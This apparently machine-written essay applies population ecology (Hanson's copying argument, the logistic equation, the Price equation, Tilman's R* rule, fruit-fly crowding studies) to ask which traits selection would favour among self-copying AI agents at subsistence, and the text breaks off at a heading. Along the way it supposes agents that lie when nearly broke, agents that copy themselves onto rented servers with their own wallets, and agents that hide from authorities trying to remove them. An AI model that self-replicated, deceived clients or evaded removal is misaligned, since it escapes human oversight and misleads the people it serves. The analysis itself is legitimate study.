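# Which traits would selection favour among copyable AI agents at subsistence?

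## How free copying could bring AI agents to subsistence

AI agents are programs, most of them now built on large language models, that carry out tasks over many steps. They browse the web, write and run code, buy services and sometimes take payment for their work. Anyone who has an agent's files and can rent a computer can start a second agent with the same skills. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that when a population can grow faster than total output, wages fall to near subsistence. AI agents are at subsistence when a typical agent's income just covers the cost of running it, leaving nothing to pay for more copies.

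If agents multiply until they barely cover their running costs, the cooperative, honest or human-friendly ones might disappear. Helping another agent, telling a client an unwelcome truth and turning down harmful work can all cost money, and an agent at subsistence has none to spare. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued in general terms that competition would favour selfish AIs. But poverty alone does not remove a disposition, meaning a stable tendency to act in a certain way. The disposition has to affect how many copies an agent leaves, and whether it does depends partly on who pays for the agents.

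### Hanson's argument from copyable minds

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) worked out the argument for "uploads", software models of particular human brains. His example is a contract lawyer who is neutral about having more people like herself around. If someone offers to pay for a copy of her, she agrees if the copy would find life worth living on a lawyer's wage. She may agree even if the copy starts in debt for its own brain and body, as long as the wage also covers the loan repayments. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, at a slightly lower wage, so copying continues until the wage reaches the lowest that she and her copies will accept.

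It would make little difference if most lawyers refused to reason this way. A few willing uploads are enough to drive wages down, as long as there are too many of them to collude to keep wages up. Pay across the profession then drops to near the lowest wage that any one capable upload will accept. Many of the earlier lawyers lose their jobs, and a large fraction of working lawyers are copies of one person.

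Hanson describes two limits at which wages could stop falling. At the "values" limit, almost no capable upload thinks a copy is worth making at the going wage. At the "subsistence" limit, a lower standard of living would reduce an upload's productivity so much that it could not afford even that standard. If human tastes stayed fixed, wages would reach the values limit first, since few people would work for bare upkeep. But Hanson expected wages to fall past that limit, because the uploads that keep copying at low wages are those that value life even when it is hard, and their copies inherit those values far more reliably than children do. Lenders would speed this up by seeking out people with extreme and pliable values, who would be most likely to repay.

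Hanson expected selection among uploads to favour whatever earns a lineage (an agent together with all the copies and successors that descend from it) the highest long-run return. That can include spending on skills and leisure, so he did not expect uploads to end up as poor as possible. In his view, uploads that copy themselves for the sake of it become numerous for a while but then lose out in both wealth and population, while those too reluctant to copy hold a shrinking share of the wealth. Only "frills" that do not raise the long-run return disappear. Cooperation and honesty might therefore survive, since either might raise that return.

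*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) estimates that once emulations of 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds exist, almost all wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and utilities. "Near subsistence" in the book can therefore mean about four times that cost. The prediction assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves to fill new openings, and that they have not organised to avoid competing with each other (quoted in a 2016 Econlib review).

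Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* also applies the economics to machine intelligence in general. In its growth model, computers at first raise human wages by complementing human labour, and can later lower them by replacing it. The path to subsistence is, if anything, shorter for AI agents than for uploads, because an upload inherits a human reluctance to work for bare upkeep, while an AI agent has that reluctance only if its training produced it. An AI agent's owner may also never ask whether it is willing to work on those terms, which leaves running cost as the main floor on its wages.

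### Where copying stops

In February 2026 the AI company MiniMax charged 1 dollar to run its M2.5 model continuously for an hour at 100 tokens (fragments of words) per second. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds up an agent's costs for model calls, outside tools, rented servers, transaction fees and failed attempts, and counts the agent as self-funding when its expected revenue at least equals the total. Suppose that all these costs together come to 1 dollar an hour, and that 1,000 agents work in some trade and earn 3 dollars an hour each.

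Whoever starts one more agent gains nearly 2 dollars an hour. Each new agent also lowers the price a little, because clients have already assigned their most valuable work. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives another reason for the price to fall, which is that the other things work requires, such as machinery and in the long run land and energy, may not multiply as fast as the workers do. Better technology can offset the fall by making each worker more productive. Suppose there is no such offset, and every additional 1,000 agents lower the hourly price by 1 dollar.

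| Agents at work | Price of an hour's work | Left after running costs | Is another copy worth making if copying is free? | And if copying costs 50 cents per hour of service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.00 dollars | 2.00 dollars | Yes | Yes |
| 2,000 | 2.00 dollars | 1.00 dollar | Yes | Yes |
| 2,500 | 1.50 dollars | 0.50 dollars | Yes | No |
| 3,000 | 1.00 dollar | Nothing | No | No |

If copying is free, it stops at 3,000 agents, when an hour's work sells for exactly what it costs to supply.

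The agents and their owners would be richer as a group if copying stopped much earlier. With 2,000 agents at work, one more earns its maker about 1 dollar an hour but lowers everyone else's price by a tenth of a cent, or 2 dollars an hour across the trade. The maker collects the gain, while other people bear nearly all of the loss. A single owner of every agent would bear the whole loss and so would stop at 1,500 agents, with the price at 2.50 dollars. Reaching subsistence therefore depends heavily on the assumption that nobody organises. Hanson noted in 1994 that some families of copies might centralise their decisions about copying to control prices.

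A one-off cost of copying makes copying stop at a higher price. Suppose it costs 500 dollars to set up an agent and fit it to its job, and the agent works for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, before a newer model replaces it. Ignoring interest, each hour of work has to bring in 50 cents towards the set-up as well as the 1 dollar of running cost, so copying stops at 1.50 dollars an hour and 2,500 agents. These agents are also at subsistence, because the extra 50 cents covers only their replacement and leaves nothing for additional agents. Once someone has spent the 500 dollars, the agent is worth running at any price above 1 dollar, so between 1 dollar and 1.50 nobody starts an agent or switches one off. After a slump in demand, the price can stay in that range until enough agents have become obsolete.

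Hanson gave a general version of this sum in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*. The wage for a job falls to the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra payoff is needed to bring two productive competitors into that job. The training cost per copy becomes very small in a large trade. Training that costs 1 million dollars adds 1,000 dollars to the cost of each copy if there are 1,000 copies, and 1 dollar if there are a million. In a small, specialised trade, the training cost per copy stays large, so the wage has to stay well above running cost to make training worthwhile.

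### Logistic growth and carrying capacity

The same figures give a growth curve. Suppose that everything left after running costs goes into new copies. With N agents at work, the price is 4 − N/1,000 dollars and each agent has 3 − N/1,000 dollars an hour left over. Dividing by the 500-dollar set-up cost gives the new copies that each agent funds per hour, and one agent in 1,000 retires every hour. Put together, the population changes at the rate

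dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

with r = 0.005 per hour and K = 2,500. This is the logistic equation, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published in 1838 and which ecologists still use as their simplest model of a population with limited resources. While N is small the bracket is close to 1 and the population grows exponentially, here doubling in just under six days. As N approaches K the bracket shrinks towards zero, and growth stops.

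K is the carrying capacity, the number of agents that the available resources can sustain indefinitely. It rises when clients want more work done or when running costs fall. Every agent is then better off until the agents multiply enough to use up the surplus. The definition of one agent is partly a convention, since a large model can use as much hardware as many small ones. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) defines an AI instance as a fixed amount of compute, so population size measures computing power rather than the number of deployed models.

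### Who keeps the earnings

Supply and demand set the price of an agent's work, but they do not determine who owns the agent, which matters a great deal for selection.

An agent might keep what it earns. Legal systems do not recognise software as an independent legal actor, and an agent has trouble getting an ordinary bank account, but it can hold a cryptocurrency wallet because whoever has the keys controls the money. Qu and colleagues describe agents that would save up, rent another server, install a copy of themselves there and give the copy its own wallet. In this arrangement, a type of agent with twice the surplus can fund twice as many copies.

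An owner may instead keep the agents' earnings. The owner then compares each agent's income with its costs, copies the profitable ones and shuts down the rest. Income still determines which agents multiply, and its effect may even be stronger, since an owner can pool the surplus of a hundred agents and spend it all on copies of the best earner. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer, such as a shared wallet or a tax on each copy's surplus, to appear before fully independent agents do.

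Other owners pay the running costs whatever the agent earns. A hospital could run an assistant out of its general budget, and a hobbyist could keep a companion program running for company. Such agents multiply when a sponsor has money to spend and likes them, perhaps for reasons unrelated to revenue. Selection can still occur, but it follows the sponsor's criteria, and thin margins in the wider market do not affect it directly. This group is smaller than it might seem, because a company that bills nobody for its internal agents may still count the salaries they save. Those savings then serve as the agents' income and determine which ones multiply.

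When agents earn much more than they cost to run, people who own none also have a motive to copy them, with or without permission. Overcoming Bias' *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* describes emulations that cost $10 a year to create in a market that pays $100, and predicts that many people would be tempted to run hidden, enslaved copies.

### What selection requires

A million identical agents could become more numerous and fall to subsistence without any change in their character. Selection can change a population's character only if individuals differ, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out these conditions in 1970, and *Evolution at the Origins of Life?* quotes them. AI agents can meet all three. They differ in their trained weights, instructions and tools, their earnings affect how many copies they leave in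 the first two ownership cases, and a copy inherits whatever its maker copies.

Fitness here means the rate at which a type of agent leaves running copies, compared with other types. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), each organism is a language model that produces its own successors, and every organism gets the same compute budget. It uses part of the budget for its own development and a fixed amount of the rest for each offspring. Selection acts only through how many offspring an organism produces and how many of those are viable, with no separate score for quality. When selection was on replication speed alone, a mutant that had destroyed its own genes, and so skipped nearly all of its training, was drawn as the parent 99 times out of 100 in generation 17. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population died out in generation 18.

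The Price equation, named after George Price, who published it in 1970, measures how far selection moves a population. Give each agent a score z for some trait and a relative fitness w, its number of copies divided by the population's average. If copies inherit the trait unchanged, as *The Price Equation Program* sets out, the change in the average score from one generation to the next is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)

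In words, the average rises if agents with more of the trait leave more copies than the others, and falls if they leave fewer. The change equals the covariance between the trait and the number of copies. Suppose half the agents are generous (z = 1) and half are not (z = 0), and that generous agents leave 0.9 copies each while the others leave 1.1. The covariance is −0.05, and the generous share drops from 50 to 45 per cent in one generation. After ten generations at the same rates, it is about 12 per cent. The full equation has a second term for changes with other causes, such as imperfect copying. *Price's equation made clear* describes the two terms as selection, which changes the frequencies of things, and everything else, which it calls "transmission".

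In the trade with the 500-dollar set-up cost, some agents might spend 30 cents an hour helping others and get nothing back. In this model they grow more slowly than the rest by the same amount whether an hour's work sells for 3 dollars or, in a crowded market, for 1.50, so their share of the population shrinks equally fast at either price. At 3 dollars their number still grows, but at 1.50 they cannot pay for their own replacements, and their number halves about every seven weeks. If the help brings back more than 30 cents an hour in extra trade, the covariance changes sign and the generous agents take over at either price.

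### r-selection and K-selection

In that example the same agents win at both prices, but often the winners differ. Density-dependent selection favours different traits when a population is crowded than when it is sparse. In 1967 the ecologists Robert MacArthur and Edward O. Wilson named its two ends after the two constants in the logistic equation, r and K. r-selection favours fast growth when resources are plentiful, and K-selection favours persistence when the population is near carrying capacity.

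Starting from the agents in the example, one type might halve its set-up cost to 250 dollars while another halves its running cost to 50 cents an hour. In an almost empty market, the first type grows nearly twice as fast as the second, at 0.011 against 0.006 per hour. But the first needs a price of 1.25 dollars to replace itself, and the second needs only 1 dollar, so at prices between those two the first shrinks while the second keeps growing. A type with both costs lower would win whether the market was empty or crowded. The distinction therefore matters only where lowering one cost means raising the other.

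### Selection and adjustment

Poverty can also change what agents do without changing which agents exist. For example, an agent may start to cut corners only when it learns its account is nearly empty. This kind of adjustment can appear within minutes in a population of identical copies and vanish as soon as money returns. Selection takes generations of copying, and it leaves agents that behave in the new way even when they are rich.

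*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which only selection could operate. Twenty agents, all running the same model and differing only in their written instructions, answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. In one version of the market, an agent received 100 units of currency for any answer, right or wrong, and paid 1 unit for each token it produced. When an agent went bankrupt, it was replaced by a new one whose instructions were a reworded copy of those of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents did not know the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so none of them could respond to being poor. Over ten runs, the average answer still shrank from 309 tokens to 160 and accuracy fell from 37 per cent to 10, as instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" spread. In a control version,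 where removal and copying were random, accuracy if anything drifted upwards, so the rewording did not cause the fall. The market was harsher than subsistence: even at the end, the average agent spent more than it earned and lived off the 1,000 units that every newcomer received.

Threatening a single agent with bankruptcy to see whether it lies measures how that agent adjusts, but doesn't show which kind of agent would leave more copies. Selection can still act on these adjustments, because copies can inherit a way of reacting to poverty. Two lineages may behave identically while money is plentiful and differ only when it runs short. At subsistence, money is nearly always short, so an agent that lies only when it is almost broke would lie much of the time, and the effect of those lies on its income would help determine how many copies it left.

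## Which competitor wins when resources run short

Once a population has stopped growing, the average agent leaves just enough copies to replace itself, but some types can still become more common while others become rarer. Robert MacArthur worked out which ones in 1962. He took earlier geneticists to be measuring fitness by r, the rate at which a type multiplies when nothing limits its growth. As Mallet recounts in *The struggle for existence* (2012), MacArthur thought that in a crowded population the carrying capacity K, the number of a type that the environment can support, replaces r in determining which types selection favours.

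Suppose that one type of agent, A, would level off at 667 agents if it had a market to itself, and another, B, at 733, and that each type's growth rate depends only on the total number of agents. When the total passes 667, A shrinks while B keeps growing. The total therefore stays above 667 until A has died out, and it settles at 733. A loses even if it multiplied ten times as fast as B in the empty market.

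On this argument, selection in a crowded population raises K, the number of individuals the environment can support. But the argument assumes that rivals of either type crowd an agent equally. We can't use the logistic equation to check this, because K is a single number that doesn't specify what the agents are using up.

### A model that includes the resource

Travis, Bassar and colleagues (2023), in *Density-Dependent Selection*, use a pair of equations that treats the resource and its consumers separately. With R for the amount of resource and C for the number of consumers, the equations are

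(1/R) dR/dt = g(1 − R/M) − γC

(1/C) dC/dt = γδR − μ

Without consumers, the resource regrows logistically at rate g towards a ceiling M. Consumers remove it at a rate that depends on their number and how good they are at finding it. They turn what they find into offspring and die at a constant rate. Each symbol has a rough counterpart in a market for agents' work.

| Symbol | In ecology | For agents | Starting value |
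|---|---|---|---|
| R | Available resource | Unclaimed paid jobs, in thousands | Set by the model |
| C | Number of consumers | Number of agents, in thousands | Set by the model |
| γ | Feeding rate | Speed at finding and winning work | 1 |
| δ | Conversion into offspring | Copies that one job pays for | 0.1 |
| μ | Death rate | Running cost and deletion, per week | 1 |

The loss rate μ combines the agents that owners delete each week with the income that the remaining agents spend on staying switched on, which the model counts as the copies that money could have bought. With 10,000 jobs open, an agent with the starting values wins 10 jobs a week. Those jobs would pay for one copy, but the losses exactly offset this gain.

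In general, a type breaks even when γδR equals μ, so its break-even resource level is

R* = μ/(γδ)

The ecologist David Tilman built a theory of competition on this quantity in 1982. When several species depend on the same single resource, the one with the lowest R* displaces the rest. It keeps growing until it has drawn the resource down to its own R*, which is too low for its rivals to replace themselves. The winner does not have to attack or even meet them. In the trade where an hour's work had a market price, the break-even price was the equivalent of R*, and the type that could replace itself at 1 dollar outlasted the type that needed 1.25.

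The rule can also cover agents that a sponsor keeps running regardless of what they earn. The sponsor's budget is then the resource, and γ measures how well an agent attracts money from it.

### Thrift, speed and generosity

In this example, open jobs regrow at a rate of 1 per week towards a ceiling of 30,000. Residents are agents with the starting values, and three other types each differ from them in one number. Thrifty agents lose 20 per cent less to running costs and deletion (μ = 0.8). Grabbers win work 50 per cent faster (γ = 1.5). Givers hand 5 per cent of their income to others and get nothing back, so a job pays for only 0.095 of a copy. A type alone in the market settles at (1/γ)(1 − R*/30) thousand agents.

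| Type | Break-even level R* (thousands of jobs) | Weekly growth rate with 30,000 jobs open | Weekly growth rate with 10,000 jobs open | Number of agents when alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 10 | 2.0 | 0 | 667 |
| Thrifty | 8 | 2.2 | +0.2 | 733 |
| Grabber | 6.7 | 3.5 | +0.5 | 519 |
| Giver | 10.5 | 1.85 | −0.05 | 649 |

A thrifty agent that appears among 667 residents finds 10,000 jobs open, 2,000 more than it needs. Its lineage doubles every three and a half weeks at first. As it spreads, the number of open jobs falls towards 8,000, and at that level the number of residents halves every three and a half weeks. Grabbers would displace both types because they reduce open jobs to about 6,700, at which the number of residents halves every two weeks and the number of thrifty agents every five.

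Givers cannot spread among residents. Residents hold the pool at 10,000 jobs, but givers need a pool of just over 10,500 to maintain their numbers, so the giver population shrinks by 5 per cent a week and halves in about 14 weeks.

The rule ranks whole agents, though, and a disposition is only part of an agent. A giver that was also thrifty would break even at about 8,400 jobs and would displace the ungenerous residents. It would lose to an equally thrifty agent that was ungenerous, but only if someone had made one.

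Exclusion also requires that the competitors share one limiting resource. With two resources, two types can coexist if each is limited by a different one and uses relatively more of it, provided that the supply of the two is suitably balanced. A small model might run short of clients while a large one runs short of hardware. Clients who will hire only generous agents would be a separate resource, and an ungenerous agent's low break-even level would not help it win them.

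Something other than income may limit the population. Travis and colleagues point out that the same logic applies when predators limit a population, and the type that can persist at the highest predator density wins. If an authority kept agents scarce by finding and removing them, work would be plentiful, and selection would favour agents that were hard to find or gave little reason for removal.

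### How well the rule predicts

Ecologists have tested Tilman's rule mostly on small organisms in controlled conditions. They measure each species' R* when it grows alone, predict the winner and then grow the species together. According to *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities*, a meta-analysis found that about 75 per cent of tests supported the theory, and 23 of 25 studies on phytoplankton supported it strongly. Much less is known about how well it predicts winners in natural communities, where conditions vary, as they probably would in a market for agents' work.

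Smith and Thieme (2013), in *Chemostats and Epidemics*, compare the rule with its counterpart for disease. Strains of a pathogen compete for hosts much as microbes compete for nutrients, but epidemic models predict that the strain with the largest basic reproduction number wins. This is the number of people each carrier infects when everyone is susceptible. In the agent model, both measures rank the types in the same order. With all 30,000 jobs open, a type would fund 30/R* copies for each one it loses, which is 3 for residents, 4.5 for grabbers and 2.85 for givers.

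Selection among existing types favours the lowest R*, but that doesn't guarantee that a lineage's own R* will fall over time. Bernhardt, Kratina and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in *The evolution of competitive ability for essential resources*, using the single-celled green alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*. They kept five populations in each of several environments for about 285 generations, in vessels where inflowing fresh medium washed some of the algae out. Then they grew ancestors and descendants under the same conditions and estimated the lowest resource level at which each could grow fast enough to replace its losses.

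Where phosphorus was scarce, the R* for phosphorus fell in all five populations, by 43 to 85 per cent. Where nitrogen was scarce, the R* for nitrogen fell in two populations, stayed the same in two and rose by 47 per cent in one. In dim light, no population came to need significantly less light, and two came to need more. Bernhardt and colleagues suggest that the ancestors' nitrogen and light requirements may already have been near the lowest they could reach. If developers had already trained AI agents hard for low running costs, the agents might likewise have little room left to improve on that measure, and selection would then act mainly on whatever costs remained.

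The algae also had a trade-off between growing fast when resources were plentiful and persisting when they were scarce. Populations with a higher maximum growth rate tended to have a higher R* for phosphorus, nitrogen and light, though the relationship was loose and explained only about 11 to 30 per cent of the variation. But Bernhardt and colleagues found no sign that getting better at using one scarce resource made a population worse at using another.

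### The same costs in a boom

The generous agents that gave away a fixed 30 cents an hour fell behind equally fast in rich and poor markets. Givers instead give away 5 per cent of their income, so they fall behind faster in a boom, when that share is more money. When all 30,000 jobs are open, they grow at 1.85 per week against the residents' 2.0, and this gap of 0.15 is three times as large as the gap at subsistence.

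In Mallet's formulation, this gap is the strength of selection. If S is the difference between two types' growth rates and p is the share of one of them, the share changes at the rate

dp/dt = S p(1 − p)

For givers that start as half the population, S is −0.15 in the boom, and they lose nearly 4 percentage points in the first week. At subsistence they would lose a little over 1 point. The formula tracks only shares of the population. Givers grow more slowly in the boom, but their number still more than doubles every three days, and it falls only at subsistence.

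Most of the fall in the givers' share happens in the lean period, although selection is weaker then, because the lean period lasts much longer than the boom. A mixed population that starts with 10 agents and grows exponentially at a rate of about 2 per week reaches 600 in roughly two weeks, and in that time the givers' share drops from 50 per cent to about 43. After another year at subsistence, it is about 5 per cent.

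In this model, the givers would die out even if booms kept recurring. Over the long run the resident population neither grows without limit nor dies out, so its growth rate, 0.1R − 1, must average zero, which means R must average 10. The givers' growth rate then averages 0.095 × 10 − 1, or −0.05 per week, the same as in a steady market.

That result depends on income rising in a straight line with the number of open jobs, but real growth levels off. Bernhardt and colleagues fitted the Monod curve to their algae's growth, which rises steeply when a resource is scarce and flattens out when it is abundant. An agent can likewise finish only so many jobs a week, so the effect of turning work down depends on how many jobs it could win. If an agent can finish 12 jobs and could win 30, it can refuse the worst 5 per cent and still fill its week, but if it could win only 10, it loses income each time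 it refuses one.

| Cost to the agent | Growth rate lost with 30,000 jobs open | Growth rate lost with 10,000 jobs open |
|---|---|---|
| Gives away 5 per cent of its income | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Pays 5 per cent more in running costs | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Refuses 5 per cent of jobs, and can finish at most 12 a week | 0 | 0.05 |

All of these agents shrink equally fast at subsistence, but their histories would differ. Selection would have been removing the generous agents and the expensive ones since the market opened. The agents that refuse some jobs would have done as well as the others until work became scarce, so success during a boom would be poor evidence that they could survive afterwards. Levelling off also weakens the argument about averages. Travis and colleagues note that fast growers and types that do well in crowds can coexist in a fluctuating environment, although they do not always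 seem to.

### When the winners are fewer

The grabbers win even though the market can hold only 519 grabbers, compared with 667 residents. This looks like a counterexample to MacArthur's result, and it comes from his assumption about crowding.

Competition is symmetric when every type has the same effect on every other. Residents, thrifty agents and givers all have γ = 1, so swapping one for another leaves the pool of open jobs unchanged. MacArthur's argument therefore applies to them, and the type that would be most numerous alone wins. Grabbers make competition asymmetric because each takes as much work out of the pool as one and a half residents. As a result, 519 grabbers put as much pressure on the pool as 778 residents would. Residents can withstand the pressure of only 667, so grabbers displace them. In this model, selection always maximises the pressure that a population can exert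 on its resource and still survive, which is the same as maximising numbers only if every agent exerts the same pressure.

When competition is asymmetric, the number of agents of each type that the market would hold is not enough to predict the winner. Travis and colleagues say the test then has to be invasion, meaning whether a few agents of one type would increase in a market that another type has already filled. A few grabbers would increase among residents, at a growth rate of 0.5 per week, but a few residents would not increase among grabbers.

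Mallet makes the point more generally with equations that give each type its own crowding effect on itself and on the other. Depending on the values, selection can raise the size of the population, lower it or leave it almost unchanged.

MacArthur and Wilson suggested in 1967 that traits which raise a population's growth rate (r) would lower its carrying capacity (K). In the table of types, thrift raises both the growth rate in a boom and the final number of agents, giving lowers both, and only speed at winning work raises one and lowers the other. Travis and colleagues report the same for the model in general. Laboratory results are also mixed, since crowded fruit flies showed the trade-off but r and K rose together in the bacterium *E. coli*. Pollution can act like a higher running cost. In a meta-analysis of 128 studies of toxins in water, cited by Mallet, the proportional fall in a species'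 equilibrium density was on average close to the fall in its maximum growth rate.

There are fewer grabbers because they slow the supply of new work, much as overfishing reduces later catches. Each grabber needs 10 jobs a week, just as a resident does. The pool refills fastest when it is half full, at 7,500 new jobs a week, and more slowly as it empties further. Residents leave it a third full, which yields about 6,700 jobs a week, while grabbers leave it less than a quarter full, which yields about 5,200.

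Paid work may not replenish the way fish stocks do. If clients post the same number of jobs every week regardless of how many are still open, grabbers still win, but the market supports as many grabbers as it did residents. The population shrinks only if taking work quickly reduces the work available later. That could happen if clients who receive too many pitches stop posting jobs, or if agents compete for people's attention and exhaust it.

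The number of agents can fall even when the flow of work is constant, if competing for that work is expensive. Suppose that clients post 6,667 jobs a week, enough for 667 residents. A new type spends 20 per cent more on running costs, all of it on advertising, which lets it win work 50 per cent faster. It breaks even at 8,000 open jobs, fewer than the residents need, so it displaces them. Each agent now needs 12 jobs a week to cover its costs, so the same flow of work supports only 556 agents. Once every agent advertises, advertising no longer gives any of them an advantage, but an agent that stopped would lose work to the others.

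In other contests, outside conditions fix the number of places. Travis and colleagues give the example of animals competing for a limited number of breeding sites, where selection determines which individuals breed but not how many. A company that licenses 50 agents to handle its accounts would create the same situation. An agent could earn more than its running costs and still be excluded if the company preferred 50 others. Bell, Kovach and colleagues, in *The ecological causes and consequences of hard and soft selection*, likewise conclude that selection's effect on a population's growth depends on the ecological context.

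### Costs that bring a return

The advertisers win even though they spend about a sixth of their income on advertising, more than three times the 5 per cent that the givers give away. The outcome in the model depends on how much of the benefit returns to the type that spends the money. Advertising brings the advertisers work that would otherwise go to others, whereas giving does nothing for the givers' own income.

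Agents that give would need only a fairly small return to survive. If giving brought them 5.3 per cent more work, perhaps because clients preferred them, their break-even level would return to 10,000 jobs. Cutting their losses by 5 per cent would have the same effect. If either change were larger, they would displace the residents.

Giving doesn't help the givers survive if everyone shares the benefit. Suppose their gifts improved the whole market and raised the ceiling from 30,000 open jobs to 40,000. The market could then hold 750 residents instead of 667. But the ceiling does not appear in the formula for R*, so the givers would still need about 10,500 open jobs, and the residents would still keep the pool at 10,000 and drive them out. Economists study the same problem in public-goods games, where each player does best by letting the others contribute.

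In the model, scarcity therefore works against any agent that loses money without a return, whether through generosity, wasted computation or a badly written prompt. We cannot tell from the model whether a particular disposition causes such a loss, because that depends on how clients, owners and other agents respond to it. For example, an honest agent might lose 5 per cent of its sales by telling clients about faults in what it sells. If it then won 6 per cent more work because those clients came back, it would break even at slightly fewer open jobs than a dishonest rival, and scarcity would favour it.

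## What crowded populations evolved, and which trade-offs software shares

In the model of agents competing for jobs, an agent can do well in a crowded market by needing less work than its rivals, finding work faster, or paying extra to find it faster. Biologists have kept flies and bacteria crowded for hundreds of generations to see which traits evolve. The experiments show how crowding changes feeding, growth and survival, but nobody tested the organisms for anything like honesty or goodwill. Applying the results to AI agents is an inference.

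### Fruit flies in crowded cultures

In *Density-Dependent Natural Selection and Trade-Offs in Life History Traits*, Mueller, Guo and Ayala (1991) began with six populations of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* that had lived at low density for nearly 200 generations. They moved flies from each population into crowded cultures. After 25 generations, the crowded populations grew faster than uncrowded controls at high density and more slowly at low density. This is the trade-off between r and K that MacArthur and Wilson had suggested.

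*Evolution of behavior by density-dependent natural selection* (1991) found that the larvae also fed faster and were less likely to pupate on or near the surface of the food. A larva that feeds faster gets more of the food before it runs out. Where a larva pupates matters because the surface of a crowded culture becomes soft and wet. In *Density-dependent natural selection does not increase efficiency* (1990), Mueller found that under similar conditions, 24 of 26 pupae on the surface died, compared with 12 of 68 on the side of the vial.

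Crowding only the larvae produced much of this change. *Interactions between density-dependent and age-specific selection in Drosophila melanogaster* (1993) reports on new populations that grew up in crowded vials but lived at low density as adults. They too evolved faster feeding, higher pupation sites and better larval survival in crowds.

### Competitive but less efficient

MacArthur and Wilson also predicted that crowding would favour efficiency, so that each fly would need less food to produce offspring. Mueller tested this on three populations of about 1,000 adults and three of 50, which had been separate for more than six years. He put 100 newly hatched larvae in each vial with a measured amount of yeast, and used the number that became adults to estimate how much food one larva needs.

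Small populations can accumulate harmful genes by chance, which could make the sparse flies look worse than selection had made them. Mueller therefore also crossed the three populations of each kind with one another, since they were unlikely to carry the same harmful genes. Among the crossed flies, larvae with crowded ancestors needed 0.43 to 0.45 milligrams of yeast, about twice the 0.19 to 0.24 needed by the others. The uncrossed populations gave mixed results, and in one pair the crowded larvae needed less. In a second test, Mueller gave single larvae from the uncrossed populations small amounts of yeast. The sparse populations had 84 survivors out of 150 larvae, and the crowded ones had 28 out of 150.

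Sarangi, Nagarajan and colleagues (2016) report in *Evolution of increased larval competitive ability in Drosophila melanogaster* that a later set of crowded populations also evolved faster feeding and lower efficiency. Like the agents that won work by spending more on advertising, these flies gave up some efficiency to get food faster.

Fast feeding seems to have a drawback that outweighs its benefits unless flies are crowded. Sarangi and colleagues report that feeding rates quickly returned to normal when researchers moved crowding-adapted flies to moderate densities. Selection might likewise remove a competitive habit from AI agents once work became plentiful, but only if the habit still had a drawback in the new conditions.

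### Different vials, different traits

Sarangi and colleagues then took four populations of flies descended from the earlier experiment's uncrowded controls and crowded them at about 600 eggs in 1.5 millilitres of food. The earlier crowded vials had held roughly 1,200 to 1,500 eggs in about 5 millilitres.

The new populations also became better competitors. After 112 generations, their larvae survived much better than control larvae when each had to share a crowded vial with a third strain. They developed faster than the controls, by about 10 hours in males and 15 in females, and needed less feeding time to complete their development. Their feeding rate was about the same, at 108.8 bites a minute in generation 37 compared with 108.2 for the controls. They lost no efficiency, and they survived at least as well as the controls at low density. Since the flies had much the same ancestry as those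 in the earlier experiment, Sarangi and colleagues attribute the different outcome to the amount of food and the number of larvae in the vial.

Travis and colleagues add that flies crowded at different food levels evolved larger eggs, which would give a larva a head start. Dey, Bose and Joshi (2012) studied another species of fruit fly in *Adaptation to larval crowding in Drosophila ananassae* and found that crowding raised its carrying capacity and lowered its maximum growth rate. They therefore saw the trade-off, whereas Sarangi and colleagues saw no sign of it in equally crowded vials.

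Hunger can have a similar effect without crowding. Vijendravarma, Narasimha and Kawecki (2012), in *Adaptation to Abundant Low Quality Food Improves the Ability to Compete*, studied flies kept at low density on extremely poor food for 84 generations. They became better at competing for good food when it was limited, again without feeding faster. AI agents that earn very little from each job might likewise become more competitive, even if they rarely lose a job to a rival.

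In the bacterium *E. coli*, r and K rose together instead. In one of the experiments behind this result, Luckinbill applied r-selection and K-selection for up to 400 generations (*An Experimental Analysis of a Life History Theory*, 1984). A trade-off limits evolution only after the easy improvements have run out. AI agents are a young technology, so there may still be many undiscovered changes that would lower both their set-up and running costs.

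### What crowding changed most consistently

The most consistent finding is that crowded populations evolve to compete better at high density. Travis and colleagues report this for nearly all laboratory studies of fruit flies and for Luckinbill's 1978 work on *E. coli*, though not for his work on the single-celled *Paramecium*. Guppies from dense populations also outcompete guppies from sparse ones.

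This ability can be hard to observe. Larvae of the pitcher-plant mosquito live in the water-filled leaves of one plant species and feed on insects trapped there. In northern Florida they are short of food all year, while in some places farther north they have plenty. Bradshaw and Holzapfel (1989), in *Life-Historical Consequences of Density-Dependent Selection in the Pitcher-Plant Mosquito, Wyeomyia smithii*, collected mosquitoes from 12 places between the Gulf Coast and Ontario and raised them at four densities, from 10 to 60 larvae per leaf. Mosquitoes from crowded regions did not multiply faster than the others at high density, or slower at low density.

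The southern mosquitoes multiplied significantly faster than the northern ones only when 20 larvae of each kind shared a leaf. There was no significant difference when five of each shared a leaf, or when each kind had its own leaf with 40 larvae. Climate also varies between Florida and Ontario, so crowding may not be the only cause. Still, a company that tested two types of AI agent separately could miss the same kind of difference, even in a very poor test market.

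Better competitors are not necessarily more aggressive. Mueller notes that fruit fly larvae compete by eating the food first, while many other species interfere with their rivals directly. Among species that fight, the effect of crowding varies. In the studies that Travis and colleagues cite, male mites that fought had more offspring at low density, but selection favoured fighting earwigs at high density. Fighting is closer to a disposition than most of the traits studied in this literature, but these cases don't support a general rule that crowding selects for hostility.

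### Why Pianka's list failed

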